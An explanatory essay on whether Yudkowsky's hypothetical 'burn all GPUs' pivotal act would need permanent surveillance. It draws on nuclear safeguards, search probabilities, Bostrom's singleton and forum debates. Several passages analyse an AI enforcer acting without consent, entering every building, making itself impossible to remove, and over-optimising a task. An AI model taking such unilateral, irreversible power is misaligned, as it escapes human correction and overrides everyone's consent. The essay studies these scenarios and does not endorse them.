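# Does a one-time disabling act need permanent surveillance to confirm it worked?

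## Disabling acts and what confirming one involves

A disabling act is a single intervention meant to remove a dangerous capability everywhere, after which the actor stops. The idea comes up mostly in writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. The standard example is an AI that destroys every graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip on which developers train large AI models, and then stops. Destroying the chips might take days, but checking whether any survived could take much longer. Because people can make new chips, the checking might never end, in which case the act would require permanent surveillance.

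The example of burning all GPUs comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his essay *AGI Ruin* (2022), he estimates that five more actors will be able to destroy the world two years after the first one can, because chips are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He concludes that the first developer has to use its AGI, while few others have one, to do something large enough to stop the rest. "Burn all GPUs" is his illustration of how large. He had already used the example in September 2021, in an online debate with Ngo about the difficulty of alignment (getting an AI to do what its makers intend). In that version, the AI's task was to build self-replicating nanomachines and "use them (only) to melt all GPUs".

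He does not advocate this. The machines would have to work in the complicated open world to "hunt down all the GPUs", and he thinks aligning them for this would be needlessly hard. He has an easier act in mind but won't name it, because every sufficiently powerful act he knows of is outside what people will discuss politically. He uses burning the GPUs as his example because he can disown it when somebody objects. He calls it a "mild overestimate" of the power required, and adds that if it weren't an overestimate, it would be the minimal act and he could not disown it. Neither text includes an order to stop, and readers disagree over whether he meant the machines to make one pass or to keep melting GPUs.

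Yudkowsky calls an act on this scale a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, much of which he wrote, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. In practice, researchers use it for a good event that secures a win or makes one far more likely. The entry gives the example of a deck of cards in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that shifts the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red is pivotal, but one that slows the dealing by 1% is not.

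Surveillance appears in Arbital's examples, though not where one might expect. Among the potential pivotal acts is a limited AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, and Arbital adds that in the nice case it does so "only temporarily" and with acceptable collateral damage. A unified world government with a powerful monitoring regime for dangerous technologies is further down, among the borderline cases. On this list a block that ends is the good outcome, and a world under watch is only doubtfully a win. (Some of the other candidates, such as a large increase in human intelligence, would need no worldwide search.)

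A temporary block still has to last long enough to be useful. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, complained in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (2022) that people were stretching the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. One reply was that delay does count if it comes with a plan for using the time. If a second project would secure a good outcome provided humanity survives for six years after AGI, then six years is enough. Without such a plan, the delay has to be able to last as long as anyone needs. If the act destroys chips, somebody has to know for the whole delay that the chips are still gone.

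### One task or a standing guardian

Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes an AI that follows a series of human orders, each of limited scope. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this a genie and contrasts it with a sovereign, an AI that pursues long-term goals autonomously. A genie is attractive because it can finish its job. It works within a limited region of space and time, with limited effort, and further effort would not improve the result. Its builders can also limit its powers to what the job needs, and they only have to explain that one job to it, whereas a sovereign would need something like a full account of what is good.

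An AI left running to make sure that nobody ever builds another GPU never finishes its task. It is still not a sovereign in the full sense, because its goal may be as narrow as the original order and nobody has to teach it how people should live.

Surveillance can be permanent even if the AI doing it stops after each job. People could send a bounded AI out to look for chips this January, switch it off, and send it out again next January. If they kept giving the order, the programme as a whole would be a guardian, even though no single run would be. Arbital names moral hazard as the obvious disadvantage of task-directed AIs, and the temptation lasts for as long as people keep using the AI.

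### Doing the act and knowing that it worked

Carrying out a disabling act, knowing that it was complete, and keeping it complete are three different things that are easily confused. An AI could melt every GPU on Earth without anyone being able to know that it had destroyed them all. Inspectors could establish beyond reasonable doubt that no GPU existed on 1 March, and a factory could still ship new ones on 1 June.

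Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* uses Disney's sorcerer's apprentice to illustrate how trying to be sure a job is done can keep it going after it is finished. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broomstick gives an outcome a score of 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1 pm and 0 otherwise, and always chooses the plan with the highest expected score. Even when the cauldron is full, the broomstick can't be completely certain of it, since its cameras or memory might be faulty, and one more bucket always raises the probability by some tiny amount. So there is always another plan that takes more effort and has a slightly higher expected score, and the workshop floods.

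The remedy is to have the broomstick accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95, so that it can carry out one such plan and then stop. Arbital concedes that this threshold is only a start, because it doesn't rule out plans that flood the workshop, and some process inside the AI might still be open-ended.

The next example uses searching instead of pouring, with invented numbers. After the act, there is a 30% chance that one cache of chips survives somewhere, and a worldwide sweep would find such a cache 80% of the time. If the first sweep finds nothing, the chance that a cache remains falls to (0.3 × 0.2) / (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7), or about 8%. After a second empty sweep, it is 1.7%. More sweeps never reduce the chance to zero, but someone who asked for 95% confidence that no cache remains can stop after two.

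That calculation optimistically assumes the sweeps are independent. If the first sweep missed a cache in a deep mine, the second will probably miss it too, so the real figure would fall more slowly or stop falling. Yudkowsky writes in *AGI Ruin* that nobody gets a thousand failed tries at burning all GPUs, because people will notice. Owners who still had chips after a nearly complete attempt would also have every reason to hide them better. Still, this part of the job can be finished if someone sets an acceptable level of doubt.

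### Stock and flow

Checking whether a chip-destroying act worked could mean looking for any of three things: hidden stockpiles, such as crates of chips that somebody moved before the act; concealed facilities, such as a data centre under a mountain or a chip factory disguised as something else; or covert rebuilding, in which somebody starts making the chips again after the act.

When a disabling act ends, a definite number of stockpiles and facilities remain, possibly zero, and a good enough search could in principle count them once. That count cannot rule out later rebuilding, which could begin at any time.

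In the invented example, two empty sweeps left about 98% confidence that no cache remained. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that someone starts rebuilding in secret. After a year without looking, confidence that the world is still free of the chips drops to about 96%, and after two years to 94%, which is below the bar. Another sweep is then due, and more will be needed later. If the yearly chance were only 0.1%, because making chips in secret is so hard, confidence would take more than thirty years to fall that far. The flow of new chips always has to be checked to some extent, but how much depends on the yearly chance of rebuilding, which is a factual question about factories and supply chains.

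Chemical disarmament has produced one clear case of each. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, announced that the United States had destroyed the last chemical munition in any country's declared stockpile on 7 July 2023, at a plant in Kentucky (OPCW, 2023). This stock therefore reached zero on a known date. On the same occasion, NDTV reported, the organisation's head, Fernando Arias, pointed to recent uses of toxic chemicals as weapons and warned that preventing their re-emergence would remain a priority.

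The distinction between stock and flow blurs in places. A chip factory that escapes the act is part of the stock, but everything it goes on to produce is flow, so missing one factory could be far worse than missing one crate. A count of the stock can also be wrong if someone moves items while it is under way. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear programmes to make sure that material for peaceful use does not end up in weapons. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists, among the methods of concealment, borrowing nuclear material from another facility to fill a gap while inspectors are present. Inspectors who wanted to count only once would therefore have to count everywhere at about the same time or seal what they had already counted.

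### Correctness and completeness

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which everything listed is accurate, and a complete one, which leaves nothing out. Suppose a country declares 10,000 H100-equivalents in three data centres. This unit expresses any mix of AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. If inspectors visit all three sites and count 10,000, the declaration is correct. But if another 2,000 are in a warehouse in another city, it is incomplete, and recounting at the data centres will not reveal them.

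Inspectors can check correctness by visiting the sites a country has declared, but to check completeness they have to look into places it hasn't declared. The IAEA's safeguards, its system of checks, used to focus mainly on declared sites. After undeclared material turned up in some of the countries under inspection, the agency began a programme in 1993 to get better at verifying completeness. This led in 1997 to the Model Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access.

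Completeness is still much harder to establish. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, 137 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an additional protocol in force that year. The IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material because it was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared.

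Even the stronger finding is not certain. The IAEA holds that absolute assurance is not possible and aims for credible assurance, which it renews in an annual report. But safeguards on a particular batch of material can end once the agency determines that the material has been consumed, is too dilute for any relevant nuclear purpose, or is practicably irrecoverable. A melted chip would be in much the same position, so nobody would need to keep guarding it.

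In one respect, the nuclear comparison makes the disabling act look easier to confirm than it is. The IAEA starts from an initial report, which a state with a comprehensive agreement must submit within about a month of the agreement taking effect. An AI that melts the world's chips without anyone's consent has no declaration to check for correctness, so confirmation depends entirely on completeness, meaning that no chips were missed.

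### Four questions about a check

Whether a check amounts to standing surveillance depends on how long it lasts, how much of the world it covers, what it reveals about people, and what access inspectors can compel.

A check is temporary, however unpleasant it is, if it ends on a set date or once confidence passes a set threshold. It is standing if it renews every year without such a condition. Nuclear safeguards on a country are standing, although each batch of uranium is under them only temporarily.

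Coverage varies just as widely. Under an IAEA item-specific agreement, inspectors deal only with the materials and facilities the agreement names. A comprehensive agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities in the state, declared or not. For chips, coverage would range from a few factories to anywhere in the world that chips could be kept.

How much a check reveals about people depends mostly on what inspectors measure. Inspectors who weigh uranium, examine seals and take swabs learn almost nothing about anyone's private life. A state can also ask for managed access, which protects commercial or security-sensitive information during a visit, provided the inspectors can still do their work. Searching for chips by electricity use would be about as impersonal if it covered only large industrial sites, but much less so if it included individual households. Reading engineers'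 messages for hints of a secret project would be surveillance by any definition.

Nuclear inspectors also have limited power to compel access, whereas Yudkowsky's nanomachines would give no notice and need nobody's permission. Routine inspections under a comprehensive agreement cover only agreed strategic points. Under an additional protocol, inspectors can ask to see other places, usually with at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. A state that cannot let them in must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them in some other way.

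A check is standing if it lasts indefinitely, but how far it is surveillance depends on how much it covers, how much personal detail it collects and how much compulsion it involves. A standing check is therefore not necessarily more intrusive than a brief one. A permanent camera at the gate of the only factory able to make some vital part would be a standing check, but it would hardly trouble anyone who didn't work there. A search of every building in the world would be the most intrusive in history, even if it ended within a week and so wasn't a standing check.

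## The case that a one-time act needs standing surveillance

Someone who dislikes surveillance and wants to destroy every AI chip once and then stop can still end up having to defend surveillance. The argument has five steps.

1. Nobody has a complete list of the world's AI chips, so whoever destroys them also has to find them.
2. A search that finds nothing is good evidence only if it would probably have found any chips that were there.
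3. Some people will want the chips back, and somebody will still know how to make them.
4. So even if no chips exist today, there may be some in five years.
5. The danger comes back with the chips. Anyone who thought it serious enough to justify destroying them has the same reason to keep looking afterwards, and to destroy whatever they find.

Much of this case follows from Yudkowsky's own premises. He writes in *AGI Ruin* that if every powerful actor refrained from building AGI, they would only delay the deadline for solving alignment, and that lifting the deadline would require completely halting both hardware and software progress across the whole Earth. Burning the GPUs once would halt hardware progress only until somebody built more, and it would not stop researchers from improving the algorithms.

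In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines a similar case in which physicists in the 1930s find a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery, rather than with kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. No government could get rid of metal, but it could ban glassmaking and confiscate windowpanes, batteries and magnets. Some people would hide these things, and bits of glass would lie around for a long time. Bostrom therefore expects the confiscation to turn into strict surveillance, with paid informants, frequent police raids on private homes and continuous digital monitoring. This is his optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up and fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

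### What an empty search is worth

The calculation for the worldwide sweeps works with any figures. If p is the chance, before anyone looks, that a hidden stock of chips exists, and d is the chance that a search would find it if it did, then the chance that a stock exists after an empty search is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

With p = 0.2 and d = 0.9, this is 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2.4%. Both inputs are illustrative, and the answer changes a lot with them:

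| Chance of a hidden stock before the search | After an empty search that finds 30% of stocks | After one that finds 60% | After one that finds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | 9% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 41% | 29% | 9% |
| 90% | 86% | 78% | 47% |

The weak search in the second column hardly changes anyone's opinion. But the bottom row may be the bigger problem, because if people almost certainly hid something, even a very good search leaves close to even odds that something is still hidden. The value of p depends largely on how much warning owners had. If the act came as a complete surprise, few would have had a reason to move their chips. If it followed years of public argument about whether to destroy them, p would be close to 1. The value of d depends on how conspicuous a hidden data centre or a warehouse full of chips is.

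The formula also treats the hidden stock as a single thing, whereas chips have many owners. Suppose a hundred organisations each have an independent 5% chance of having hidden some chips, and searchers with d = 0.9 search them all and find nothing. Each organisation then has only about a 0.5% chance of still having a hidden stock, but the chance that at least one does is about 41%. Searchers could therefore be rightly confident about each organisation and still have good reason to doubt that they had found everything.

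### Ten years without looking

There may also be a chance, say 5% a year, that somebody starts rebuilding in secret. Without surveillance, the risk of a missed attempt over ten years is about 40% (1 − 0.95^10). Surveillance that catches nine in ten attempts reduces the yearly risk to 0.5% and the ten-year risk to about 5%.

These figures leave out the 2.4% chance that a hidden stock survived the act. Including it, the ten-year risk is about 42% without a watch and 7% with one. Suppose the searchers had instead put all their effort into the original search, so that it would have found 99% of stocks rather than 90%. The chance of a surviving stock would drop to about 0.25%, but the ten-year risk without a watch would still be 40%, because nearly all of that risk comes from rebuilding.

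The 5% is also illustrative, but it has a precedent. Allison and Herzog's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (December 2025) uses the same rate for secret attempts to build nuclear weapons and supports it in two main ways. First, about ten technologically advanced states know how to produce the material for a bomb but haven't built one, and if each has a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, the total is 5%. Second, four clandestine programmes came to light between 1991 and 2024, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. That would be about 11% a year, but the Iraqi and North Korean programmes began before 1991, and without them the rate is 6%.

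The count includes only discovered programmes, so the true rate could be higher. All four countries also risked getting caught, and that risk presumably deterred some others. Allison and Herzog allow for this in part of their model, where the rate of attempts can rise from 5% to as much as 20% a year once concealment is far ahead of detection. At 20% a year with nobody watching, the ten-year risk would be 89%. Comparing 40% with 5% may therefore understate what surveillance achieves, because it counts the attempts that surveillance catches but not the ones it deters.

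Their main concern is that surveillance that works now may not keep working. They compare technologies that help a state build a bomb unnoticed, including AI, with technologies that help others detect it. If AI progress levels off, their model gives an expected 0.17 undetected attempts over ten years, or a 16% chance of at least one. If the technologies that help with building and hiding keep doubling every seven months, the expected number is 0.40, or 1.44 if weak detection encourages more attempts. Large early investments in detection almost eliminate the risk if AI progress levels off. If the doubling continues, they lower the expected number only from 0.40 to 0.39, or from 1.44 to 0.90 if weak detection encourages attempts. They present the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast. The model also fits a chip-destroying act imperfectly, because a successful act would remove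 much of the AI that makes hiding easier.

The nuclear case also differs from the calculation above because catching an attempt doesn't necessarily stop it. Israel destroyed Syria's reactor in 2007, but North Korea built nuclear weapons even though the world knew about its programme. Surveillance that catches nine attempts in ten cuts the risk to 5% only if somebody is willing and able to shut down all nine.

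The other difference is that GPUs have a large ordinary market, including games, film effects and scientific work. After the act, manufacturers would rebuild openly and as fast as they could unless somebody enforced a ban. A 5% chance of a secret attempt therefore already assumes that somebody is enforcing one.

### Enforce or wait

In a 2022 comment on *AGI Ruin*, snimu made much the same point. Whoever destroys the GPUs must either keep an AI running to enforce a ban on GPUs, or destroy them once and wait. If they wait, others will build more, and by then the people who destroyed the first ones will probably be in prison or dead.

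Snimu also doubted that enforcement made sense. If an AI powerful enough to enforce the rule runs on GPUs, then GPUs still exist, which seems to contradict the rule. If it runs on something else, then GPUs weren't necessary for AGI and there was little point in destroying them. Snimu added that a superintelligence trying to minimise the number of GPUs would do best by wiping out all intelligent life on Earth, since people would otherwise keep making them.

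The pseudonymous essayist gwern, who often writes about AI, replied that he had never read Yudkowsky as proposing that the nanobots burn all GPUs once and then destroy themselves. He read it "more as a persistent thing", and thought that burning all GPUs persistently would be quite pivotal.

They also disagreed about how much a ban on GPUs would achieve. Snimu pointed out that central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers, could already run AI models that had been state of the art less than ten years before. On this view, destroying the GPUs would only cause a delay. Gwern answered that a GPU is about 20 times better for this work. He cited an estimate that the cost of training a given AI model had been halving every 16 months. Even if CPUs improved at that rate, they would need at least half a decade to catch up. He expected it to take decades, because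 researchers make progress by training many models, and with only CPUs they would train far fewer.

Snimu conceded that CPUs are much worse for AI, and wasn't confident that anyone could train a large model without GPUs. Gwern conceded that if the AI only burned GPUs, somebody would eventually buy enough CPUs to build a new AGI on hardware outside the AI's definition of a GPU. He didn't consider this a serious objection. He wrote that the term "pivotal act" might be too strict to be useful if it required guaranteeing safety until the Sun becomes a red giant.

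In his reply, gwern avoids snimu's dilemma by denying that the act was ever a single act, but this concedes a great deal about the need for surveillance. Machines that persistently burn GPUs have to keep finding new ones, so they also carry out standing surveillance. The loophole he describes would also tend to make them watch more over time. Chip designers would have a strong incentive to work out how the machines recognise a GPU and then make something just different enough to avoid detection. To keep up, the machines would need a broader definition, and a broad enough one would include many ordinary computers.

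Snimu's case against enforcement is weaker than the case against waiting. A ban on GPUs can exempt the computer that enforces it without contradiction. The exemption gives the enforcer a monopoly, much as police carry guns in countries that ban private ones. The enforcer also doesn't have to minimise anything. Its makers could order it to keep the number of GPUs below some level while doing no more than a stated amount of damage, much as Arbital's broomstick can stop once the cauldron is probably full.

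Two other readers also discussed lasting enforcement in the same comments. Chris van Merwijk had assumed that Yudkowsky meant a single act to buy a bit of extra time. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, thought that if a small country such as Iceland carried out the act, it would need a way to avoid being bombed in response and would have to keep destroying any new GPUs until humanity had decided what to do next. He called this much harder than making all GPUs stop working for a year. Van Merwijk came to suspect that anyone who could do it safely could almost immediately set up a permanent AI security service against misaligned AI. He wasn't confident of this, partly because such a service might have to monitor software constantly.

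Van Merwijk and Bensinger differ about how long the surveillance would last. Van Merwijk's security service is permanent, while Bensinger's enforcement ends when humanity has made up its mind, although he would be happy for some of the arguments to take twenty years or even a hundred.

### The enforcer's position

An enforcer has to be able to stop anyone on Earth from making chips, including the most powerful governments, and to survive their attempts to get rid of it. This comes close to what Bostrom (2005) calls a singleton in *What is a Singleton?*, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. By his definition, the agency can prevent any threat to its existence and supremacy, and can effectively control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

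A chip enforcer would need most of the first power but very little of the second. It could let people set their own taxes and elect their own governments, as long as none of those governments could overrule it on chips. Bostrom similarly suggests that a superintelligent singleton might enforce only certain background conditions, such as basic security, and so be almost undetectable in everyday life. He also thinks that an agency with a decisive lead in AI could use that lead to stop others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter most for its own security.

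This is about the most attractive form that standing surveillance could take. People would go about their business, and attempts to build GPUs would somehow fail. Even if nobody notices the surveillance, it may collect as much information as a kind that people resent. To find a hidden factory, the enforcer has to see whatever evidence would reveal it, which may include private messages.

The enforcer might also be impossible to remove. Bostrom writes that a singleton could be perpetually stable if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent challenges from within. When a country is badly run, other countries may overtake it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better example, but a bad singleton has no neighbours to do this. An enforcer that interfered only with chips would be less dangerous than a world dictatorship, but people who came to think the ban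 was a mistake might have no way to end it.

### Bostrom's scheme for watching everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* considers how to police a dangerous technology without relying on a superintelligence. Bostrom hypothesises that some level of technology makes the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world first changes how it governs itself. States currently can't reliably stop individuals from committing even the most serious crimes, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. A few people would destroy civilisation even if it greatly harmed them too. If such people could do it with easily available materials, Bostrom argues, states would have to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing.

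He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon," in which everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in every direction. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and surroundings. If anything looks suspicious, the feed goes to a monitoring station, where an officer can question the wearer over an audio link or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors of their own, which include most indoor spaces. For privacy, the system blurs intimate body parts, and it can hide faces until they are needed for an investigation.

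Bostrom calculates that monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1% of world GDP if it cost about $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion a year for eight billion people. He supposes the technology's price might fall to $140, and is not estimating what the tags would have cost when he wrote. He thinks the system could save money overall, because countries would spend less on police, courts and prisons.

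Bostrom also discusses a case closer to a disabling act, in which the danger comes from states and nuclear weapons give whichever country strikes first a decisive advantage. The obvious solution would be for a world authority to have all the weapons dismantled, then set up inspections with "whatever level of intrusiveness is necessary" to guarantee that nobody makes new ones. Here a one-time act leads directly to a standing check. But Bostrom mentions an alternative, in which the authority keeps some nuclear weapons itself as a buffer against anyone who does make new ones. With chips, the equivalent would be a trusted institution that kept enough computing power to stay well ahead of any secret project. It could then notice a new project somewhat late without losing its lead.

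Bostrom doesn't recommend the freedom tags. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He offers no judgement about whether more surveillance and stronger global government would be good overall. Both could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and people who knew everything they did was recorded might become guarded and conventional. Even building the system and leaving it switched off would create what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before it could operate, and he thinks it might be prudent to start with partial measures, such as tracking key biology equipment.

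Readers often miss that the scheme is conditional. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Bostrom doesn't say mass surveillance is necessary in general. The passage at issue concerns a biological technology so powerful that one malicious person could cause a pandemic and kill billions.

### How much watching the argument supports

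The argument for standing surveillance is right that confidence decays when nobody is looking. This is true regardless of the dispute about AGI or the choice of 5%, because any constant yearly chance of rebuilding above zero adds up. But it doesn't follow that the surveillance has to cover everyone, or that people need to be confident forever.

In the ten-year example, the risk depends on the share of attempts that surveillance catches, not on how many people or places it covers. If it catches nine attempts in ten, the risk is the same 5% whether it covers a handful of factories or has everyone wear a camera. Bostrom says that whether preventive policing is feasible depends on how long the dangerous preparations take, how observable they are, and whether anyone can tell them apart from innocent activities. A bomb made of glass and a battery is about the worst case on all three. He also thinks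 that restricting materials and equipment works well against some threats, though not when the ingredients are already widely available.

Chip factories are much easier to watch than glass. When Jonathan Paulson, commenting under *AGI Ruin*, suggested bombing all the advanced ones, another commenter, Vaniver, asked whether this would stop the work or just drive it underground. Paulson replied that going underground wasn't a realistic concern because cutting-edge factories are so expensive. The expense does mean that very few organisations could try, and watching those few would reveal nothing about how everyone else lives. But expense alone doesn't make a factory visible, and a government could afford a secret one. Existing chips are harder to watch because they could be in any building, but searching for them, unlike watching factories, can end.

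Most of the benefit also comes well before the watch is perfect. Going from no watch to one that catches 90% of attempts lowers the ten-year risk by 35 percentage points, while going from 90% to 99% lowers it by a little over four more. Yudkowsky could argue that those four points justify almost any measure if a single missed project kills everyone. That is the best reason for wanting a total watch, but it treats every missed attempt as a catastrophe. A secret project still has to make enough chips and then train a dangerous AI with them before anyone notices. If one missed attempt in five got that far, the ten-year risk of catastrophe with the 90% watch would be about 1%, and improving the watch to 99% would lower that risk by about 0.9 points. Some people would still want the improvement, but they would have to weigh it against the dangers of the watch itself.

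Surveillance would also fail if people had to be confident forever. Surveillance that catches nine attempts in ten makes the risk build up about ten times more slowly but doesn't stop it. The risk still reaches 39% after a hundred years and passes 50% after about 138. So anyone who regards such surveillance as a solution has accepted that the confidence only needs to last for a limited time.

That time could be fairly short. Yudkowsky writes of having to prevent somebody else from destroying the world "in six months or three years". At the same 5% rate, the risk over three years is 14% without a watch and 1.5% with one. Over the six years that a second project might need, the risks are 26% and 3%. So a watch is well worth having even for a short delay, but it could have an end date.

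The end date might be hard to keep to. Van Merwijk mentioned in passing that the people who released the GPU-destroying machines could give them a timer or conditions. A timer is simple, but it could run out before anyone had solved alignment. A condition such as "until humanity has decided what to do" would need somebody to judge when it had been met. Whoever ran the surveillance would be tempted to say that it hadn't, so the surveillance could easily become permanent.

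The ten-year example assumes that the chance of rebuilding is the same every year, and whether the watch could ever safely end depends largely on that assumption. Suppose the chance starts at 5% but halves every five years, as engineers retire and people lose interest. Without a watch, the total risk would then never rise above about a third. With the nine-in-ten watch it would never exceed 4%, and most of that would come in the first ten years, so the watchers could gradually stop. Yudkowsky instead expects the chance to rise, because better algorithms will let weaker and weaker actors build AGI with a smaller and smaller share of the world's computing power. If he is right, a secret project will need fewer chips each year, and the watchers will have to find smaller and smaller projects.

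## The case that a one-time act can end

The ten-year calculations assumed that someone destroys the world's AI chips, that other people keep trying to get chips back, and that whoever destroyed them has to stay confident for as long as the attempts continue. Those who think a disabling act can be finished dispute different parts of this. Whoever carries out the act may need to stay confident for only a few years, or may be able to change the situation without removing every chip. The machines that carry out the act may have searched everywhere by the time they finish. Or the act may stop the supply of new chips, so that a single search for old ones is enough.

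### Buying time for a known purpose

The purpose of burning the world's GPUs is to give people time to finish something else, usually working out how to align a powerful AI. Once they have an aligned AI that can protect the world from misaligned ones, a forgotten crate of chips isn't much of a threat, so they no longer need to know whether one exists.

Nobody has to watch for rebuilding if the work takes less time than rebuilding would. Suppose that nobody could train a dangerous AI within ten years of the act, however hard they tried, and that the work takes five. Even an attempt that started right after the act would be at least five years from succeeding when the work was done.

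How long rebuilding takes depends on what the act destroys. If it destroys only the chips, factories can start replacing them the next day. *AI 2040: Plan A*, a 2026 scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes the American and Chinese governments delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A commenter suggested destroying the chip factories as well, and guessed that it would then take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge AIs again, even at full speed. If this one person's guess is roughly right, a five-year project would finish well before the rebuilding did.

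The project may take longer than five years. Nobody has ever aligned a superintelligence, so nobody knows how long it takes. If researchers have a 20% chance of succeeding in any given year, they will need five years on average, but there is an 11% chance that they will still be working after ten years and a 3.5% chance after fifteen.

Other purposes would almost certainly take longer than rebuilding. One reader of *AI 2040* wanted to use a long pause to make people more intelligent, so they could make better decisions about AI. A co-author replied that raising everybody's IQ by three standard deviations, or 45 points, was almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely even within 60. Most people would probably wait until the first enhanced children had grown up before wanting the same for their own.

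The commenter who wanted to destroy the factories had an even longer-term purpose. The commenter thought that over the next hundred years the world might make as much progress towards democracy, stability and peace as Europe has made since 1926, and that the great powers might become as friendly as France and Germany are now. That may well be a good reason to wait, but nobody could say exactly when the wait was over.

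The purpose might also be to reach an agreement rather than to make a discovery. The scenario is set in 2040, in a world that has dismantled its chip industry. The economy has recovered and people have learned to live without computers, but the negotiations about how to restart AI safely look as if they will never end.

Even if the project runs late, nobody has to commit to permanent surveillance from the start. People would know how the work was going, and they wouldn't have to decide in the first year whether to watch factories in the twelfth. If rebuilding takes at least ten years, a search in the ninth year would come before any attempt could finish, and a serious attempt would by then have a half-built industry that the search could find. One search every nine years would be enough while the project continued, though searches would have to be more frequent if better algorithms let people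 build a dangerous AI with fewer or worse chips. For a purpose with a recognisable end, periodic searches are a much smaller commitment than permanent surveillance from the day of the act.

### Acts that don't have to be complete

Arbital has an example of a pivotal act that involves no worldwide search. An AI's builders have restricted it from modelling human minds in great detail, but it can design and build molecular machinery. They tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible, and it finds a way to do this without simulating whole human brains as test cases. The builders then use the device to scan, say, fifty researchers and run the copies at 10,000 times normal speed.

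At that speed, each copy would have 10,000 years for research in one calendar year, and the fifty copies would have half a million years between them. Without the device, the same fifty people would be racing the rest of the world at equal speed and would have little time to check their work.

Arbital counts this as pivotal because it would greatly improve the odds of saving the world, even though the researchers would still have to solve alignment and might fail.

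Uploading the researchers adds something instead of removing something, so it only has to work on one machine in one place. Burning the GPUs, by contrast, fails if a large enough stockpile survives anywhere. The operators can confirm that the upload worked by talking to the uploaded researchers, without knowing how many chips anybody else has.

Uploading researchers isn't a disabling act, because it leaves every dangerous project intact. It therefore arguably doesn't answer whether a one-time removal needs surveillance. It is still relevant to whether anyone should accept the surveillance, since much of the case for accepting it is that nothing else would work. But uploading may be harder than it sounds. An AI would need to understand the brain extremely well to copy one accurately, and by the time anybody had such an AI, a less careful rival might have one just as powerful.

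A bigger problem is that even if the researchers solve alignment, a careless company could ignore the solution. After 10,000 years of thought, the researchers might recommend burning all the GPUs. More hopefully, they might find a method so cheap and easy that hardly anyone would have a reason to build an AI without it. That would deal with everyone who is merely in a hurry, but not with people who want to cause harm.

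The two acts might work better together. If an AI burned everyone else's GPUs and then ran the researchers for a year, then at the rate used earlier, there is only a 5% chance that anyone would have even started rebuilding in secret by the time the researchers finished. However, the copies need computers to run on. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an older essay by gwern, argues that brain emulation takes so much computing power that governments could delay it by regulating chip factories. Anyone who wanted both acts would have to exempt some computers from the first act or have the AI build new ones.

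A real disabling act can also succeed without being complete. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a compute threshold, an amount of computing above which somebody could break an AI agreement. If a dangerous project needs 100,000 H100-equivalents and the act leaves only scattered stocks of a few hundred, the act has worked, provided nobody can bring enough of them together. Inspectors would then need to confirm that no large stock survived, which is easier than confirming that no chip did.

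### An act that searches as it goes

To melt every GPU, Yudkowsky's nanomachines have to reach every GPU. Nobody has a list of them, so the machines have to go everywhere a GPU could be, which leaves nowhere else to search. On this view, inspectors sent out afterwards would only repeat the same search less thoroughly.

This avoids the most awkward result in the earlier table, the 47% chance that a stock survived even a very good search. Raising the search's success rate from 90% to 99% cuts that chance to about 8%, and a rate of 99.9% cuts it to under 1%. Human inspectors are unlikely to get near 99.9%, but machines that pass through every building, mine and shipping container might.

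The machines also don't need a list of every chip. Nobody knows exactly how many exist, but the Earth's size is known, so the machines can work through it place by place. They would have to stay in each place until they had finished everywhere, so that nobody could move chips into areas already cleared. They would also need to know what counts as a GPU. According to Arbital, an AI of this kind can potentially question its users before and during a task, so it could ask whether games consoles and museum exhibits count before melting them.

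This is total surveillance while it lasts. The machines enter bedrooms and military bunkers without permission, but they need to collect very little information. A machine that can tell whether an object is a GPU, and keeps no record of anything else, would collect less information about a household than an electricity meter reader does. If the search finished in a week and the machines really kept no records, many people might prefer it to decades of milder inspections. But they would have only the AI's assurance that the machines had kept no records and had stopped searching.

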